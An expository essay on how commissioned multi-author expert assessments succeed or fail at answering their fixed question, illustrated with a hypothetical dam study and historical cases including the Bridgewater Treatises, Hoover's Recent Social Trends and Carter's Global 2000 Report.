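# Commissioned multi-author assessments with a fixed question: how integration succeeds or fails

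## What is a commissioned assessment, and when is it integrated?

A commissioned assessment is a report that a group of experts writes to answer a question set by someone else. Governments and international bodies order many of them, usually to inform an upcoming decision that depends on several sciences. The best-known producer is probably the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), founded in 1988. Other bodies assess the ozone layer, atomic radiation, the loss of species and, most recently, artificial intelligence. The practice is much older. The Bridgewater Treatises of the 1830s, for instance, were commissioned through a bequest.

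The experts usually divide the question among their fields and write separate chapters. Someone then has to turn the chapters into an answer, which can go wrong even when every chapter is good.

Clark, Mitchell and Cash (2006), in *Evaluating the Influence of Global Environmental Assessments*, define an assessment as a formal effort to assemble selected knowledge and make it public in a form meant to be useful for decisions. By "formal" they mean that an outsider can fairly easily identify the products, the participants and the authority that issues the report. "Selected" leaves open how much the experts cover, and whether they do new research or only evaluate existing knowledge. Publication separates an assessment from confidential advice. A commissioned assessment with a fixed question is narrower because a sponsor also sets the terms, and the whole report is supposed to answer one question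 settled before the work begins.

Some other documents resemble commissioned assessments. In an edited book, the editor collects chapters on a theme, but no one has to give a joint answer. A systematic review answers a preset question, but usually a narrow one and by a single method, which Simply Psychology's *Scoping Review* describes as an exhaustive search followed by a formal appraisal of every study. A petition signed by experts shows how many people endorse a conclusion its drafters had already written. An average of forecasts gives a number without an argument, because each forecaster answers the whole question alone and the answers are then combined arithmetically.

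### The parts, in order

A commissioned assessment starts with a sponsor that pays for or mandates the report. The sponsor may be a US federal agency offering a contract, or a government that sends a request to the plenary of IPBES, the intergovernmental platform that assesses biodiversity. The commission also limits what the report covers. For example, the United Nations General Assembly created a committee in 1955 to evaluate the sources and effects of atomic radiation. Velasco, Fournier-Tombs and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation*, point out that its mandate leaves out economic effects and the benefits of the technology. The committee therefore can't be faulted for not telling a government whether to build reactors.

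The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, describe their procedure in booklets for committee members and reviewers, which the US Environmental Protection Agency reprinted in *NRC Report Development Procedures* (2016). Staff and board members work out the question with the sponsor in a "statement of task" before they choose any authors, because the question determines what expertise the committee needs. A governing board must approve the statement and sometimes turns a study down because it thinks the question is badly framed. Authors who later find the question inadequate can petition to change it. The board scrutinizes these petitions because a committee balanced for one question may be wrong for another.

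There is some disagreement about who should write the question and how firmly it should be fixed. Scholes, Schreiner and Snyman-Van der Walt (2017), in *Scientific assessments*, would let funders set the mission and scope but not the questions. Those would come from discussions between experts and stakeholders, and the authors would turn them into a "Zero Order Draft", an annotated table of contents that a board then approves. Clark and colleagues describe a school of thought that goes further, in which the questions keep emerging for as long as scientists and policymakers work together. One reason to let the questions change is that a sponsor who does not yet understand a problem may well ask the wrong thing. But if the question keeps changing, nobody has a standard by which to judge the finished report. The Zero Order Draft looks like a sensible compromise, because the experts can improve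 the question before it is fixed and can then be held to it.

The next step is to choose the authors. IPBES bases the choice on the outline and explains in its call for nominations which disciplines the chapters require. A National Academies committee has roughly 10 to 20 members, who serve as individuals and not as delegates of an organisation. Some assessments are far larger. The South African study of shale gas that Scholes and Schreiner helped to lead drew on more than 200 authors and expert reviewers for 17 topics.

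The authors divide the work into chapters, which can be whole volumes in a multi-volume assessment. At the National Academies, one committee member often drafts a chapter alone, but the entire committee is the "author of record" and signs off on the draft. For workshop proceedings, by contrast, the National Academies' current guidelines require every view to be attributed to a named participant, and reviewers are asked to flag any sentence that a reader might mistake for a consensus.

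Two more texts, a synthesis and a summary, are based on the chapters. The synthesis combines the chapters into an answer to the fixed question, and the person or group who writes it is the integrator. The summary is a short text for decision-makers, many of whom will read nothing else. Sometimes one text serves as both. The booklets that EPA reprinted normally limit a summary to 5,000 words and an executive summary to 1,000. A summary may omit some of the report's conclusions, but it may not distort the report or go beyond it.

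The timing of review varies. In the scheme of Scholes and colleagues, two or three specialists comment on the first full draft and anyone may comment on the second, so most of the criticism arrives before the board accepts the summary. Reviewers for the National Academies receive the complete report, including the summary, along with the statement of task. They judge whether the arguments are sound and whether the report addresses that task, not whether they agree with the findings. According to the booklets, the most common fault in drafts is a conclusion without adequate documentation.

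### Two tests and three outcomes

"Integrated assessment" already has at least two technical meanings. The National Academies' *Major Challenges to Achieving an Effective Assessment Process*, a chapter from a study of global change assessments, distinguishes a synthesis report that draws loosely on several sciences from a computer model that explicitly links social, biological and physical systems. Neither is guaranteed to answer a sponsor's question. A report can include chapters from every discipline without answering it, and the people who write the summary can ignore a model's output, however thoroughly the model links those systems.

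A more useful definition is that a report is integrated when it answers its fixed question and the answer depends on the chapters and is consistent with them. Readers can test this by asking whether the report answers its question, and whether the answer would have changed if the chapters' findings had been different.

An answer is judged against the question the sponsor set, even if a reader would have preferred a different one. A report can conclude that the evidence does not settle the question, provided that it explains what is missing and why it matters. The answer also need not be unanimous. The National Academies allow a committee member to append a dissent of up to 5,000 words, and they warn committees against agreement so thin that it explains nothing.

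It is harder to tell whether the answer would have changed, because nobody can rerun the assessment with different findings. A reader can instead follow the argument back from the conclusion to the passages that support it, then suppose that one of those findings were different and check whether the conclusion would have to change. An assessment that lets readers follow its argument back in this way is called traceable. Not every finding has to matter, but if no finding that the authors might realistically have made could have changed the answer, the answer did not come from the findings.

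Ordinary peer review covers part of this. The InterAcademy Council (IAC), an international organisation of science academies, asks its reviewers whether the report addresses its whole charge, whether evidence and argument support the conclusions, and whether the executive summary is consistent with the other sections. Consistency is a weaker requirement than dependence, because a chair who had made up his mind beforehand could write a summary that happened to contradict nothing in the chapters.

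The tests have three possible outcomes. A report may give no answer. It may give a detached synthesis, which is an answer that the chapters do not support or that omits their main findings. Or it may pass both tests and give an integrated answer.

### Three experts and a dam

Suppose a town council asks an engineer, an economist and a lawyer a single question, whether the town should keep its old dam. Each writes a chapter.

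The engineer finds that the dam would not survive a large flood in its current condition. Repairing it would cost £4 million and keep it safe for thirty years, while removing it would cost £3 million. The economist finds that the reservoir is worth £5 million to the town over those thirty years, in today's money. The lawyer finds that the town's licence to hold back the river will soon expire, and that the law allows renewal only if the town builds a fish pass. In this example, all three are right.

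In one version of the story, the town clerk binds the chapters together and adds a closing page advising councillors to weigh the dam's engineering, economic and legal considerations carefully. The report contains no errors, but it doesn't answer the question. It may even do harm, because a councillor who reads only two of the chapters will notice that a £5 million reservoir seems to justify a £4 million repair.

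In another version, the chair of the group, who learned to swim in the reservoir, writes a two-page summary. He says the town should keep the dam because it is part of the town's heritage and the engineer has confirmed that a repair is possible. The engineer did confirm that, but nobody studied heritage, and he leaves out the fish pass. If the repair cost twice as much, or the lawyer found that the town could never renew the licence, the chair could leave his summary unchanged. This makes it a detached synthesis, even if keeping the dam turns out to be the right decision.

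In the last version the group appoints an integrator, who reads the lawyer's chapter and notices that nobody has priced the fish pass. The lawyer had no way to price it, and the engineer did not know that the town would need one. She goes back to the engineer, who puts it at £6 million. Keeping the dam now brings in £5 million and costs £10 million, a net loss of £5 million. Removing it loses £3 million. The report recommends removal, shows the sum, and lists what would have reversed it:

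| Findings | Keep (£ million) | Remove (£ million) | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| As the experts found | 5 − 4 − 6 = −5 | −3 | Remove |
| Repair costs 1, not 4 | 5 − 1 − 6 = −2 | −3 | Keep |
| Reservoir is worth 8, not 5 | 8 − 4 − 6 = −2 | −3 | Keep |
| Law requires no fish pass | 5 − 4 = +1 | −3 | Keep |

Any one of the three experts could have reversed the answer. A slightly cheaper repair, at £3.5 million, would not have changed it, which is fine. The deciding figure was in none of the original chapters and appeared only because someone took a legal finding to an engineer.

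### Why sponsors divide the question, and what it costs

The council divided its question because no single person available had mastered dam engineering, economics and water law. Larger questions also require several kinds of expertise. The National Academies give the example of climate change, in which human activity alters physical processes that in turn affect society. They argue that an assessment needs the right mix of disciplines to be credible politically as well as scientifically.

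The drawback is that no chapter author is responsible for the answer. The engineer, the economist and the lawyer can each defend every line of their own chapters while the town gets bad advice or none. A committee of fifteen can deal with this by making every member answerable for the whole text, as the "author of record" rule does. It is hard to see how 200 people could each be meaningfully answerable for the whole text, so a large assessment has to make somebody in particular responsible for the answer.

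It also has to check that the job was done, which is easy to overlook. Scholes and colleagues list six questions that a board should ask before it accepts an assessment, covering the process, the balance of the author teams, the coverage of stakeholders' questions, the choice of reviewers, the handling of comments, and the clarity of the language. None of the questions is about whether the main conclusion follows from the chapters. Elsewhere they insist that authors trace each assertion to a primary source or flag it as expert judgement. This helps, but a text can have a sound source for every sentence and still draw the wrong conclusion from them together.

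Sponsors and authors can also choose how tightly to join the parts. According to the National Academies, linked assessments keep most of the detail of the separate studies but fit together imperfectly, so they miss some feedbacks or treat them only in words. Fully integrated assessments fit together better because they simplify. In the dam example, the integrator's sum leaves out a possible feedback. If the fish pass draws water from the reservoir, the lake will be lower in summer and worth less than £5 million, and the economist would have to redo her chapter.

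### Integration, truth and influence

An integrated answer can be wrong, because it depends on the chapters and any mistakes in them. If the engineer had overestimated the repair cost by £3 million, the report would have passed both tests but recommended removing the dam when the town should have kept it. Readers of an integrated report can find such a mistake afterwards and see how it affected the conclusion, which they can't do with the chair's two pages.

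An integrated answer can also miss something that no chapter covered. The National Academies observe that even the most thoroughly integrated assessments often neglect equity, partly because authors struggle to agree on how much one group's losses should count against another's gains. The dam calculation has this gap too, since it gives equal weight to a pound lost by the fishing club and a pound saved by the taxpayer.

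Influence is a separate matter. Clark and colleagues initially treated it as the difference between what governments and others do after an assessment and what they would have done without it. *Information as Influence*, related work by Clark, Mitchell and colleagues, traces that difference to whether an audience finds an assessment salient, credible and legitimate. Salience is close to the requirement that a report answer its question. Legitimacy depends more on who commissioned the report and whether the process looked fair, both of which an integrator can do little to change.

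The Global Biodiversity Assessment of 1995 is the standard cautionary example. More than 1,500 scientists contributed to it, and Scholes and colleagues rate its technical quality as high. But its organisers developed it largely independently of the national governments that were meant to use it, and those governments mostly ignored it. An assessment can still be influential without an official request. Attempts to make the Millennium Ecosystem Assessment of 2005 a formal intergovernmental process failed, and it relied on foundations, non-governmental organisations and companies for support, but Scholes and colleagues judge that it was very influential, including among government conservation agencies.

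## Why did the Bridgewater Treatises not add up to one argument?

The Bridgewater Treatises, published in London between 1833 and 1836, are eight works of natural theology, the attempt to learn about God from nature and reason instead of scripture. Its main argument, the design argument, is that the order of the world and the way living things suit their surroundings are evidence of a designer. William Paley had published the classic version in 1802, and the Treatises covered similar ground with a specialist for each science. All eight authors reached the conclusion their sponsor wanted, but nobody combined their reasons into a single case for it.

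### The Earl's will

Thompson (1949), in *The Bridgewater Treatises*, reconstructs the commission largely from the letters of the people who carried it out. Francis Henry Egerton, the last Earl of Bridgewater, was a clergyman and classical scholar who lived in Paris. In 1819, before he inherited his fortune, he asked his older brother, without success, to guarantee £4,000 for "a work or works" on God's power, wisdom and goodness.

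The Earl of Bridgewater died in 1829 and left £8,000 for a work on God's power, wisdom and goodness "as manifested in the Creation". The Victorian Web reproduces the notice about his will printed in the treatises. The president of the Royal Society, Britain's leading scientific body, would choose a "person or persons" to write the work and to print and publish a thousand copies. The Earl wanted "all reasonable arguments" and suggested sources including digestion, the human hand and "the whole extent of literature". The authors would keep the profits.

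Davies Gilbert, the president at the time, consulted the Archbishop of Canterbury and the Bishop of London so that nobody could accuse him of favouritism. In June 1830 the Archbishop suggested that he ask several eminent people to outline a plan together and then each write one part. Their joint plan would have resembled the Zero Order Draft that some modern assessments use. But by the end of the month Gilbert and his advisers had settled on eight authors, each writing a section under his own name, and they then drew up the list of subjects themselves. Gilbert thought the sections might fill two volumes, but they eventually filled twelve.

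| Author, in series order | Subject | Volumes | Year | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thomas Chalmers, theologian | How the world suits the human mind and conscience | 2 | 1833 | 16s |
| John Kidd, physician | How the world suits the human body | 1 | 1833 | 9s 6d |
| William Whewell, Cambridge scholar | Astronomy and general physics | 1 | 1833 | 9s 6d |
| Charles Bell, surgeon | The hand | 1 | 1833 | 10s 6d |
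| Peter Mark Roget, physician | Animal and vegetable physiology | 2 | 1834 | £1 10s |
| William Buckland, geologist | Geology and mineralogy | 2 | 1836 | £1 16s |
| William Kirby, clergyman and entomologist | Habits and instincts of animals | 2 | 1835 | £1 10s |
| William Prout, physician and chemist | Chemistry, meteorology and digestion | 1 | 1834 | 15s |

Topham (1998), in *Beyond the "Common Context"*, puts each author's payment at £1,000, although the Bishop of London had told Chalmers to expect £700 to £800 after publication costs. The astronomer John Herschel turned down the treatise on astronomy because he thought such an obvious financial inducement would weaken the effect of his testimony, and Whewell wrote the treatise instead.

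In February 1831 the *Literary Gazette* described the authors as competitors for a legacy, and Buckland persuaded Gilbert to publish an account of how he had chosen them. A more serious objection was that Gilbert had misread the will. According to C. R. Weld's history of the Royal Society, which Thompson quotes, some people who accepted the choice of authors believed that the Earl wanted one work, and that if no single person could write it, two or more should have compiled it together. The phrase "a work" in the will supports this reading, but the Earl's request of 1819 had allowed for several.

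### Eight authors and no editor

Topham finds that Gilbert volunteered no guidance to the authors beyond the terms of the will and the eight titles. When Whewell wrote to ask how popular his treatise should be, Gilbert replied that it should instruct "all well educated persons" and could put technical matter in the notes, but he did not pass this advice on to the others. Kidd wrote for people who could read Greek, while Whewell modelled his treatise on Mary Somerville's attempt to popularise Laplace's astronomy.

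Gilbert left office at the end of November 1830, two weeks after the invitation to Kirby went out. With the Earl dead and Gilbert gone, nobody who had set the terms could enforce them. The next president, the Duke of Sussex, agreed to extend the deadline when the writers asked for more time. Roget acted as the group's unofficial secretary, but he had no authority to impose a common approach.

The authors met at least twice. Thompson knew only of a meeting in October 1832, but Topham cites letters that show an earlier one in December 1830. There they agreed on the format of the books, a minimum length of 300 pages and a uniform appearance. The 1832 meeting dealt with the loss of their publisher, and Roget doesn't mention anyone comparing outlines in his report of it. No one had the job of editing the treatises together or writing a conclusion. The closest thing to a conclusion is Chalmers's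 last chapter, on the uses and weaknesses of natural theology, which ends the first treatise in the series.

Gilbert and the bishops divided the subject in a way that made overlap almost inevitable. They gave six authors a branch of science or part of one. They asked Kidd and Chalmers to show how the external world suits the human body and the human mind, respectively, and almost anything in the other six books could serve as an example of that. Reviewers accused Kidd of intruding on the subjects of all seven colleagues. Bell wrote an entire volume on the hand, and Kidd also gave it a fifteen-page chapter, thirteen pages of which quote the ancient physician Galen. Kidd also discussed Napoleon's ambitions, and Chalmers attacked the English poor laws.

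After the earliest treatises appeared, the *Edinburgh Review* and *Fraser's Magazine* complained that an editor should have gone over them. The *British Critic* disagreed, arguing that letting each author study and write independently was worth some repetition.

The authors made some effort to avoid repeating one another. Roget left the voice and hearing to Bell, and Kirby and Buckland both mention changes they made after reading earlier volumes. David Brewster was probably exaggerating when he wrote in the *Edinburgh Review* that the authors had never seen one another's work. But avoiding repetition is much easier than building one argument, which would have required the authors to agree on what they were arguing.

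The treatises had different aims. As worded, the Earl's commission assumed God's existence and covered only his attributes, and Chalmers read it that way. Prout thought the treatises should also prove God's existence. Kidd declined to maintain "a formal argument" and supplied facts from which religious readers could draw their own conclusions.

They also emphasized different features of nature. Whewell argued that nature's general laws suggest an intelligence even before anyone knows what the laws are for. Chalmers gave less weight to the laws than to the arrangement of matter, because laws acting on badly arranged matter could still produce chaos. Someone writing a conclusion would have had to explain how these arguments fitted together, or choose between them.

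### Where the authors contradicted each other

Some of the contradictions concern physics. Whewell believed that a medium fills the space between the planets and stars, and Bell and Buckland did not. Kirby believed in a vast underground ocean and supposed that reptiles lived in it. Whewell and Buckland rejected the ocean.

Kirby and Buckland also disagreed, more importantly, about the history of the earth. Thompson cites both for the view that the Bible is not a science textbook and that God's revelation in scripture cannot contradict his revelation in nature, but they applied this view very differently. Buckland held that the rocks had formed over long ages before humans existed. He reconciled this with Genesis by placing an interval of indefinite length between the first verse, in which God creates the heavens and the earth, and the days of creation.

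Kirby drew conclusions about natural history from religion. He thought God would not have left the world for ages without a rational creature to glorify and serve him, and concluded that extinct animals could not have lived and died long before humans existed. He believed they had probably died out when God made the earth harder for sinful humans to live in. He also thought it unlikely that any animal ate flesh before the Fall.

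This difference concerns the subject the Earl set, and it leaves the two treatises with incompatible explanations of the same fossils. In Buckland's account, the fossils are evidence of God's care, since new forms of life appeared that suited each change in the earth, whereas Kirby attributes the extinctions to human sin.

Buckland took advice on Genesis and reported the approval of two bishops and Oxford's professors of divinity and Hebrew, none of whom was a Bridgewater author. Kirby's geology horrified some reviewers who had welcomed the series and feared that he would discredit the other volumes.

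Another quarrel was about who is entitled to speak on design. Whewell, who had himself taught mathematics at Cambridge, argued that people who discover a law of nature tend to look beyond it to whoever made it, whereas people who spend their time deducing the consequences of known laws come to treat the laws as the ultimate cause. He therefore proposed to "deny to the mechanical philosophers and mathematicians of recent times any authority" on how God governs the universe, and suggested that they might be worse placed than other people to approach the subject.

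Charles Babbage, a professor of mathematics at Cambridge who designed calculating machines, printed Whewell's words on the title page of *The Ninth Bridgewater Treatise* (1837) and set out to refute them. Nobody had invited him to contribute, and The Spectator's review, *Babbage's Ninth Bridgewater Treatise*, noted that he had no claim to a share of the legacy. One of his arguments draws on his calculating machine, which he could set to follow one rule for a long time and then depart from it. An observer would think the machine had broken its law, although both the rule and the departure were part of a more general rule from the start. Babbage suggested that apparent exceptions to the laws of nature might work the same way, and that this would give people a higher idea of God's wisdom and power.

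Babbage accepted the Earl's conclusion and objected only that Whewell had shut mathematicians out of the argument for it. The series had no procedure for handling such an objection, and Babbage answered Whewell in a separate book. The Spectator found that very few of the book's fourteen chapters had much to do with one another.

### A fixed question or a fixed answer

The treatises had no editor to cut Kidd's pages on the hand or to ask Kirby and Buckland to settle their differences, or at least acknowledge them. The commission also had another defect that an editor could not have repaired.

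The Earl fixed the answer, not just the question, before the experts had done their work, so they could only decide how to support it. He asked for a work that would illustrate God's power, wisdom and goodness, which ruled out a finding that these were hard to detect. J. G. Children of the British Museum was even more explicit when he wrote to invite Kirby on behalf of the Bishop of London. He told Kirby that the main point was "the demonstration of wisdom and design", and that his examples must be as striking as possible. Whewell called his own aim a "prescribed object".

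Chalmers, Roget and Kidd each took contrasting facts as evidence of God's design or character. Chalmers considered an effect that depends on many separate circumstances to be especially impressive evidence of God's power. The human mind seemed to him to depend on only a few, but he took that as evidence of God's wisdom in getting results with the simplest machinery. Roget found evidence of design in both the uniformity of the inanimate world and the variety of the living one. Kidd thought that freaks among animals should remind people of God's power, and that their rarity should assure people of his kindness. He also suggested that if geologists could not find clear traces of Noah's flood, God might have obscured them to exercise people's faith.

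Some of these inferences may be defensible on their own, but it is hard to think of an observation that the authors would have counted against the conclusion. If there was none, the eight specialists would have agreed whatever they had found, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it may look. By the tests in the previous section, the answer did not depend on the chapters.

The treatises repeat and contradict one another because they had no overall editor. Paley's book suggests that the fixed answer was not the cause. Paley was defending the same conclusion and was no more likely than the Bridgewater authors to abandon it, yet he produced a clear and continuous argument because he wrote the whole book himself. A capable editor could have done something similar with the twelve volumes. But because the answer was fixed, readers could not have learned from even a well-edited version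 whether the conclusion was true.

The fixed answer may also have made an editor seem unnecessary. In the dam example, the experts' findings supported different decisions, so someone had to compare them before the town could decide. Every Bridgewater treatise already reached the required conclusion, without anyone having to reconcile Kirby's fossils with Buckland's. This is a guess about why Gilbert and the bishops never appointed an editor, but it fits how little they asked of the authors.

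The authors could have asked which parts of nature give the best evidence for each of the three attributes, a question the Earl's terms left open. Whewell admitted that astronomy offers little direct evidence of care for the comfort of living things, which an argument for goodness needs. Prout thought that chemical processes proved God's wisdom and power especially well because people understood them less than mechanical ones. Judgements like these could have shaped a concluding chapter, even though the overall verdict was fixed.

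The timetable would have made it difficult to write a chapter drawing the eight treatises together. Whewell's treatise came out in March 1833 and Buckland's in September 1836, so an editor who wanted to read all eight first would have had to hold the earliest back for three and a half years. An editor could still have added a synthesis as a ninth volume, but the only ninth volume to appear was Babbage's.

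### What readers got from the series

The treatises sold far better than the book trade expected. John Murray, one of London's leading publishers, backed out in 1832 because he doubted that even a thousand copies would sell. William Pickering, who replaced him, usually printed 500 copies of a book, but he began the series with 1,000 of Whewell's treatise and ended it with 5,000 of Buckland's. According to Topham, Pickering had more than 60,000 copies in print within fifteen years, an average of about 7,500 for each of the eight treatises, and over forty periodicals carried more than 120 reviews. Pickering sold only 258 copies of another work of natural theology, by George Crabbe, over a similar period and at about the same price.

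The treatises sold in large numbers for such expensive books, according to figures in Topham (1992), *Science and Popular Education in the 1830s*, although a comment on The Victorian Web holds that they were too expensive to sell very widely. The full set cost £7 16s 6d. Topham notes that even a comfortably middle-class householder might have as little as 48 shillings a week, so a set could cost more than three weeks' income. Sales understate the readership because many people could borrow copies. The treatises were common in the libraries of mechanics' institutes, which offered books and lectures to working people, and the village library in Dukinfield spent 7 per cent of its annual book budget on Roget's treatise alone.

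Many of these readers had little use for the Earl's conclusion. Charles Darwin took notes on half of Buckland's treatise in 1840, mainly on examples that might support or challenge his theory. The atheist Charles Southwell, in prison for blasphemy, used the same book as a source on how one species might turn into another. Robert Hyde Greg, a Manchester merchant, read it aloud in the evenings with his wife, although both disapproved of its theology. Topham concludes that many people read the series as a safe, largely non-technical survey of current science. He also argues that none of the writers had set out mainly to explain the philosophy of the design argument.

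J. D. Yule, in a Cambridge thesis of 1976, judged the treatises unoriginal, probably superfluous and certainly insignificant as works of natural theology. Yule also thought that some of them were valuable popular accounts of their sciences, and Topham quotes him in support of his own interpretation. The two judgements are compatible because popular science books don't need a joint conclusion. Someone who wanted to learn about physiology could read Roget and ignore the other seven. The sales are therefore evidence that people wanted accessible science with a religious framing, but little evidence of whether the series made a good case for God's power, wisdom and goodness.

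"Insignificant" seems too harsh for Buckland's treatise. Thompson considers it the most influential of the eight because it dealt with the age of the earth, which was dividing the public. Buckland had earlier attributed the strata to Noah's flood, and many clergymen were astounded when he gave this up. The geologist Charles Lyell expected the treatise's rapid sale to do much to spread correct ideas. The Earl had not fixed an answer on the earth's age, so Buckland could conclude that the strata were too thick and numerous for one flood to have laid them down.

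## How can a large assessment end without answering its question?

The Earl of Bridgewater decided in advance what his authors should conclude, but a sponsor who leaves the conclusion open may still not get an answer, as three large American assessments show. President Hoover ordered a survey of American society without naming a decision it should inform. President Carter's agencies projected the state of the world in 2000 from assumptions that contradicted one another. A ten-year research program on acid rain delivered its first assessment two years late, after cutting back the economic work needed for a decision about pollution controls.

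### Recent Social Trends

In September 1929 Herbert Hoover asked a group of leading social scientists to examine how American society was changing. The purpose was to produce a report that "might supply a basis for the formulation of large national policies" (quoted in Holcombe, 1933, *Report on Recent Social Trends in the United States*). Hoover named the members of his Research Committee on Social Trends that December. According to Americans for the Arts' *The Arts in American Life*, they were to clarify problems that the country already faced or might face later. The economist Wesley Mitchell chaired the committee and the sociologist William Ogburn directed its research.

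The committee published *Recent Social Trends in the United States* in 1933, in two volumes and more than 1,600 pages. It drew on twenty-nine separate surveys, according to the Online Archive of California's register of the committee's records. In his *Statement on the Report of the President's Research Committee on Social Trends*, Hoover called the report the first attempt he knew of to study all the fundamental social facts at once. He valued the effort to relate those facts under a common standard of measurement far more than any of the details.

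Hoover asked for "a basis" for policies without saying which policies, so it is hard to say what would have counted as an answer. Almost any accurate account of American life could have served as a basis. The town council in the dam example, by contrast, could tell whether its experts had advised it to keep the dam. Angell (1933), in a review also titled *Recent Social Trends in the United States*, praised the report as the most complete inventory that any civilization had taken of its own activities. An inventory is useful, but readers must still work out which of the 1,600 pages matter for a given policy.

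Ogburn's idea of science made this harder. The historian Robert Bannister, in lecture notes for Swarthmore College's *History 47*, places him among sociologists who thought a scientist should study "trends" and leave "causes" alone. Suppose one chapter shows that families are moving to cities and another shows that they are having fewer children. A government that wants to influence either trend needs to know whether city life leads to smaller families, whether both trends follow from something else, such as wages, or whether they merely coincide. Accurate figures for both trends can't show which explanation is right, even if they share a standard of measurement.

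The committee also wrote a joint "Review of Findings", where it could connect the chapters. But to the extent that the specialists kept to trends, as Ogburn preferred, even good policy advice had to rest on the committee members' own beliefs about causes rather than on the chapters.

The historian Charles Beard doubted that anyone could present facts without interpreting them. In an address to the American Historical Association, he argued that every written history selects and arranges facts, and that doing so is "an act of choice, conviction, and interpretation respecting values". His argument also applies to Hoover's committee. It published a monograph on the arts, for instance, so somebody had decided that the arts belonged in a survey of the nation's emerging problems. That decision may have been sensible, but authors who promise only facts have little reason to explain such decisions,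 and readers can't easily challenge them.

The report was more successful as a source of data. Angell thought the researchers had gathered their material with great care, and Beard himself drew on the committee's findings when he wrote about social trends. Readers with their own questions could learn a good deal from it, as readers of the Bridgewater Treatises could from Roget's physiology.

### The Global 2000 Report

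Carter asked a more definite question. In May 1977 he directed the Council on Environmental Quality, a White House office, and the State Department to spend a year studying "the probable changes in the world's population, natural resources, and environment" up to 2000. He intended the study to be the foundation of the government's longer-term planning. The study took three years and cost a million dollars, according to EBSCO's *The Global 2000 Report Is Issued*. Eleven other agencies helped produce the report, which ran to more than 800 pages.

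The report's main conclusion was that, if present trends continued, the world in 2000 would be more crowded, more polluted and less ecologically stable, and many people's lives would be more precarious. This conclusion drew on projections from many separate models. In *The Global 2000 Report to the President*, a reissue of the summary volume, the study's director, Barney (1991), explains how the staff fitted them together.

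The staff relied as far as possible on models that the agencies already used. The agencies had built these at different times, with different methods and for different purposes. Nobody had designed them to work together, so the staff had to run the projections in sequence. Population and gross national product came first, in 1977. In late 1977 and early 1978 the agencies used those figures to estimate demand for food and other resources. The environmental projections followed in 1978 and 1979. Later results could not be used to revise earlier projections. The food specialists, for example, had finished by the time the environmental specialists reported that farmland was deteriorating, so they could not use that finding.

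Fish are the clearest example of what went wrong. The food specialists assumed that the catch from traditional fisheries would grow as fast as the world's population. The fisheries specialists concluded that the catch could not sustainably rise above its present level. Since the study expected the population to grow from 4.09 billion in 1975 to 6.35 billion in 2000, the gap between the two assumptions is easy to work out:

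| | 1975 | 2000, as the food specialists assumed | 2000, as the fisheries specialists projected |
|---|---|---|---|
| World population (billions) | 4.09 | 6.35 | 6.35 |
| Total catch (1975 = 100) | 100 | 155 | 100 |
| Catch per person (1975 = 100) | 100 | 100 | 64 |

More than a third of the catch in the food projections was therefore fish that the fisheries specialists didn't expect to exist. Correcting the fish figure would have required further changes, because people who ate less fish would presumably have needed more of other foods. Growing those would have taken extra land, water and fertilizer, which other models covered.

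Oil caused a similar problem. Nicholas Yost, who had been the Council on Environmental Quality's general counsel and directed the follow-up to the study, explains in *Global Future* (Yost, 1981) that the Energy Department could plan to burn a barrel of oil in machines while the Agriculture Department planned to turn the same barrel into fertilizer, though each projection could be sound on its own. The study expected food production to rise 90 per cent between 1970 and 2000 while farmland grew only 4 per cent, so nearly all of the increase had to come from higher yields. Those yields depended on fertilizer, pesticides, irrigation and machinery, which depended heavily on oil and gas. Yet the study's tables of energy use stopped in 1990, ten years before its food tables, and it expected oil production to approach its maximum during the 1990s.

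The usual remedy for double counting is to add up what every sector needs and compare the total with the supply. Barney's staff couldn't do this because most of the projections did not state clearly what each sector needed. Those projections were based on the assumption that each sector would get enough capital, energy, land and water, whatever the others were using.

The resource projections also contradicted the environmental ones. Some resource specialists assumed that land, air and water would keep providing more without extra cost or maintenance. The environmental specialists expected erosion, salt and waterlogging to damage soils around the world, and estimated that an area of cropland and grassland about the size of Maine was already becoming barren each year.

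The staff did try to reconcile the figures. Marion Clawson, of the research institute Resources for the Future, describes the attempt in *Entering the Twenty-First Century*, a critical review in the institute's magazine, *Resources*. The agencies produced first drafts in six weeks, then met a small group of outside experts for a "weekend synthesis meeting". The meeting exposed inconsistencies, and the agencies had two months to revise their drafts. The staff also adjusted some projections, but did not publish the size or direction of the adjustments or say whether the agencies had agreed to them. A reader tracing a figure back to an agency's model could find that the two didn't match and be unable to learn why.

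The study's longest chapter, on the environment, ended with a forty-page section called "Closing the Loops", on whether the earlier projections were realistic given the environmental damage they implied. Clawson read this section as "virtually a total repudiation" of the agencies' work and wondered why anyone had published the projections only to refute them. One possible reason is that Barney's staff also wanted to find out how well the government could make such projections. Printing the agencies' figures next to their defects makes sense for that purpose, but it was confusing for a president who wanted to know what to plan for.

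Clawson also saw a contradiction between the summary, which said life would become more precarious, and the study's figures, in which life expectancy rose by 18 per cent in poorer countries. But this increase was another input that nobody went back to check. The population specialists had assumed it at the start, before the other specialists had projected food or environmental damage, so it isn't good evidence that people would live longer under the conditions the rest of the study described.

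Barney's staff argued that the inconsistencies made the study too optimistic, so better projections would only have strengthened its warning. They were right about the fish and the oil, because counting something twice makes it look more plentiful. Their argument is less clear for the study as a whole, because the forest projections may have been too pessimistic. These assumed that the world would go on losing 18 to 20 million hectares of forest a year. Clawson points out that the study itself cited much lower estimates, including a commonly used one of 10 to 12 million hectares for tropical forests and a projection that the annual loss would fall to 4 million by 2000, though he concedes that the estimates are not strictly comparable. If some errors made the future look better and others made it look worse, nobody could know the size of the overall error, or be sure of its direction, without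 redoing the projections together.

Carter therefore got an answer about the general direction of events, but no set of figures that could all be true at once. Barney's staff acknowledged that federal agencies could not always produce projections good enough for long-term decisions, and they blamed a lack of coordination more than a lack of money.

A more consistent method already existed. The economist Wassily Leontief had directed a model of the world economy for the United Nations in which every industry's inputs had to come out of some industry's output. A computer solved all the equations simultaneously, so two industries could not use the same barrel of oil. Leontief said that such a model could not predict the future but could rule out internally inconsistent futures. A 1982 review by the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, noted that the model needed enormous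 amounts of data, and that one critic found it contained too many assumptions for anyone to judge whether the total picture was reasonable. The model also left out the effects of economic growth on ecosystems, so although it would have avoided the double counting in Global 2000, it would have missed the damage to the soil.

The follow-up to Global 2000 left out a different comparison. Its task force stated that it had not compared the merits of its recommendations, which officials from 23 agencies had prepared in separate groups covering 13 problem areas. A president with a limited budget would not have known from them whether to spend the next million dollars on family planning or on forests. Carter, who wanted recommendations as well as projections, received them in January 1981, days before he left office. According to Yost, his administration had no chance to adopt them as policy.

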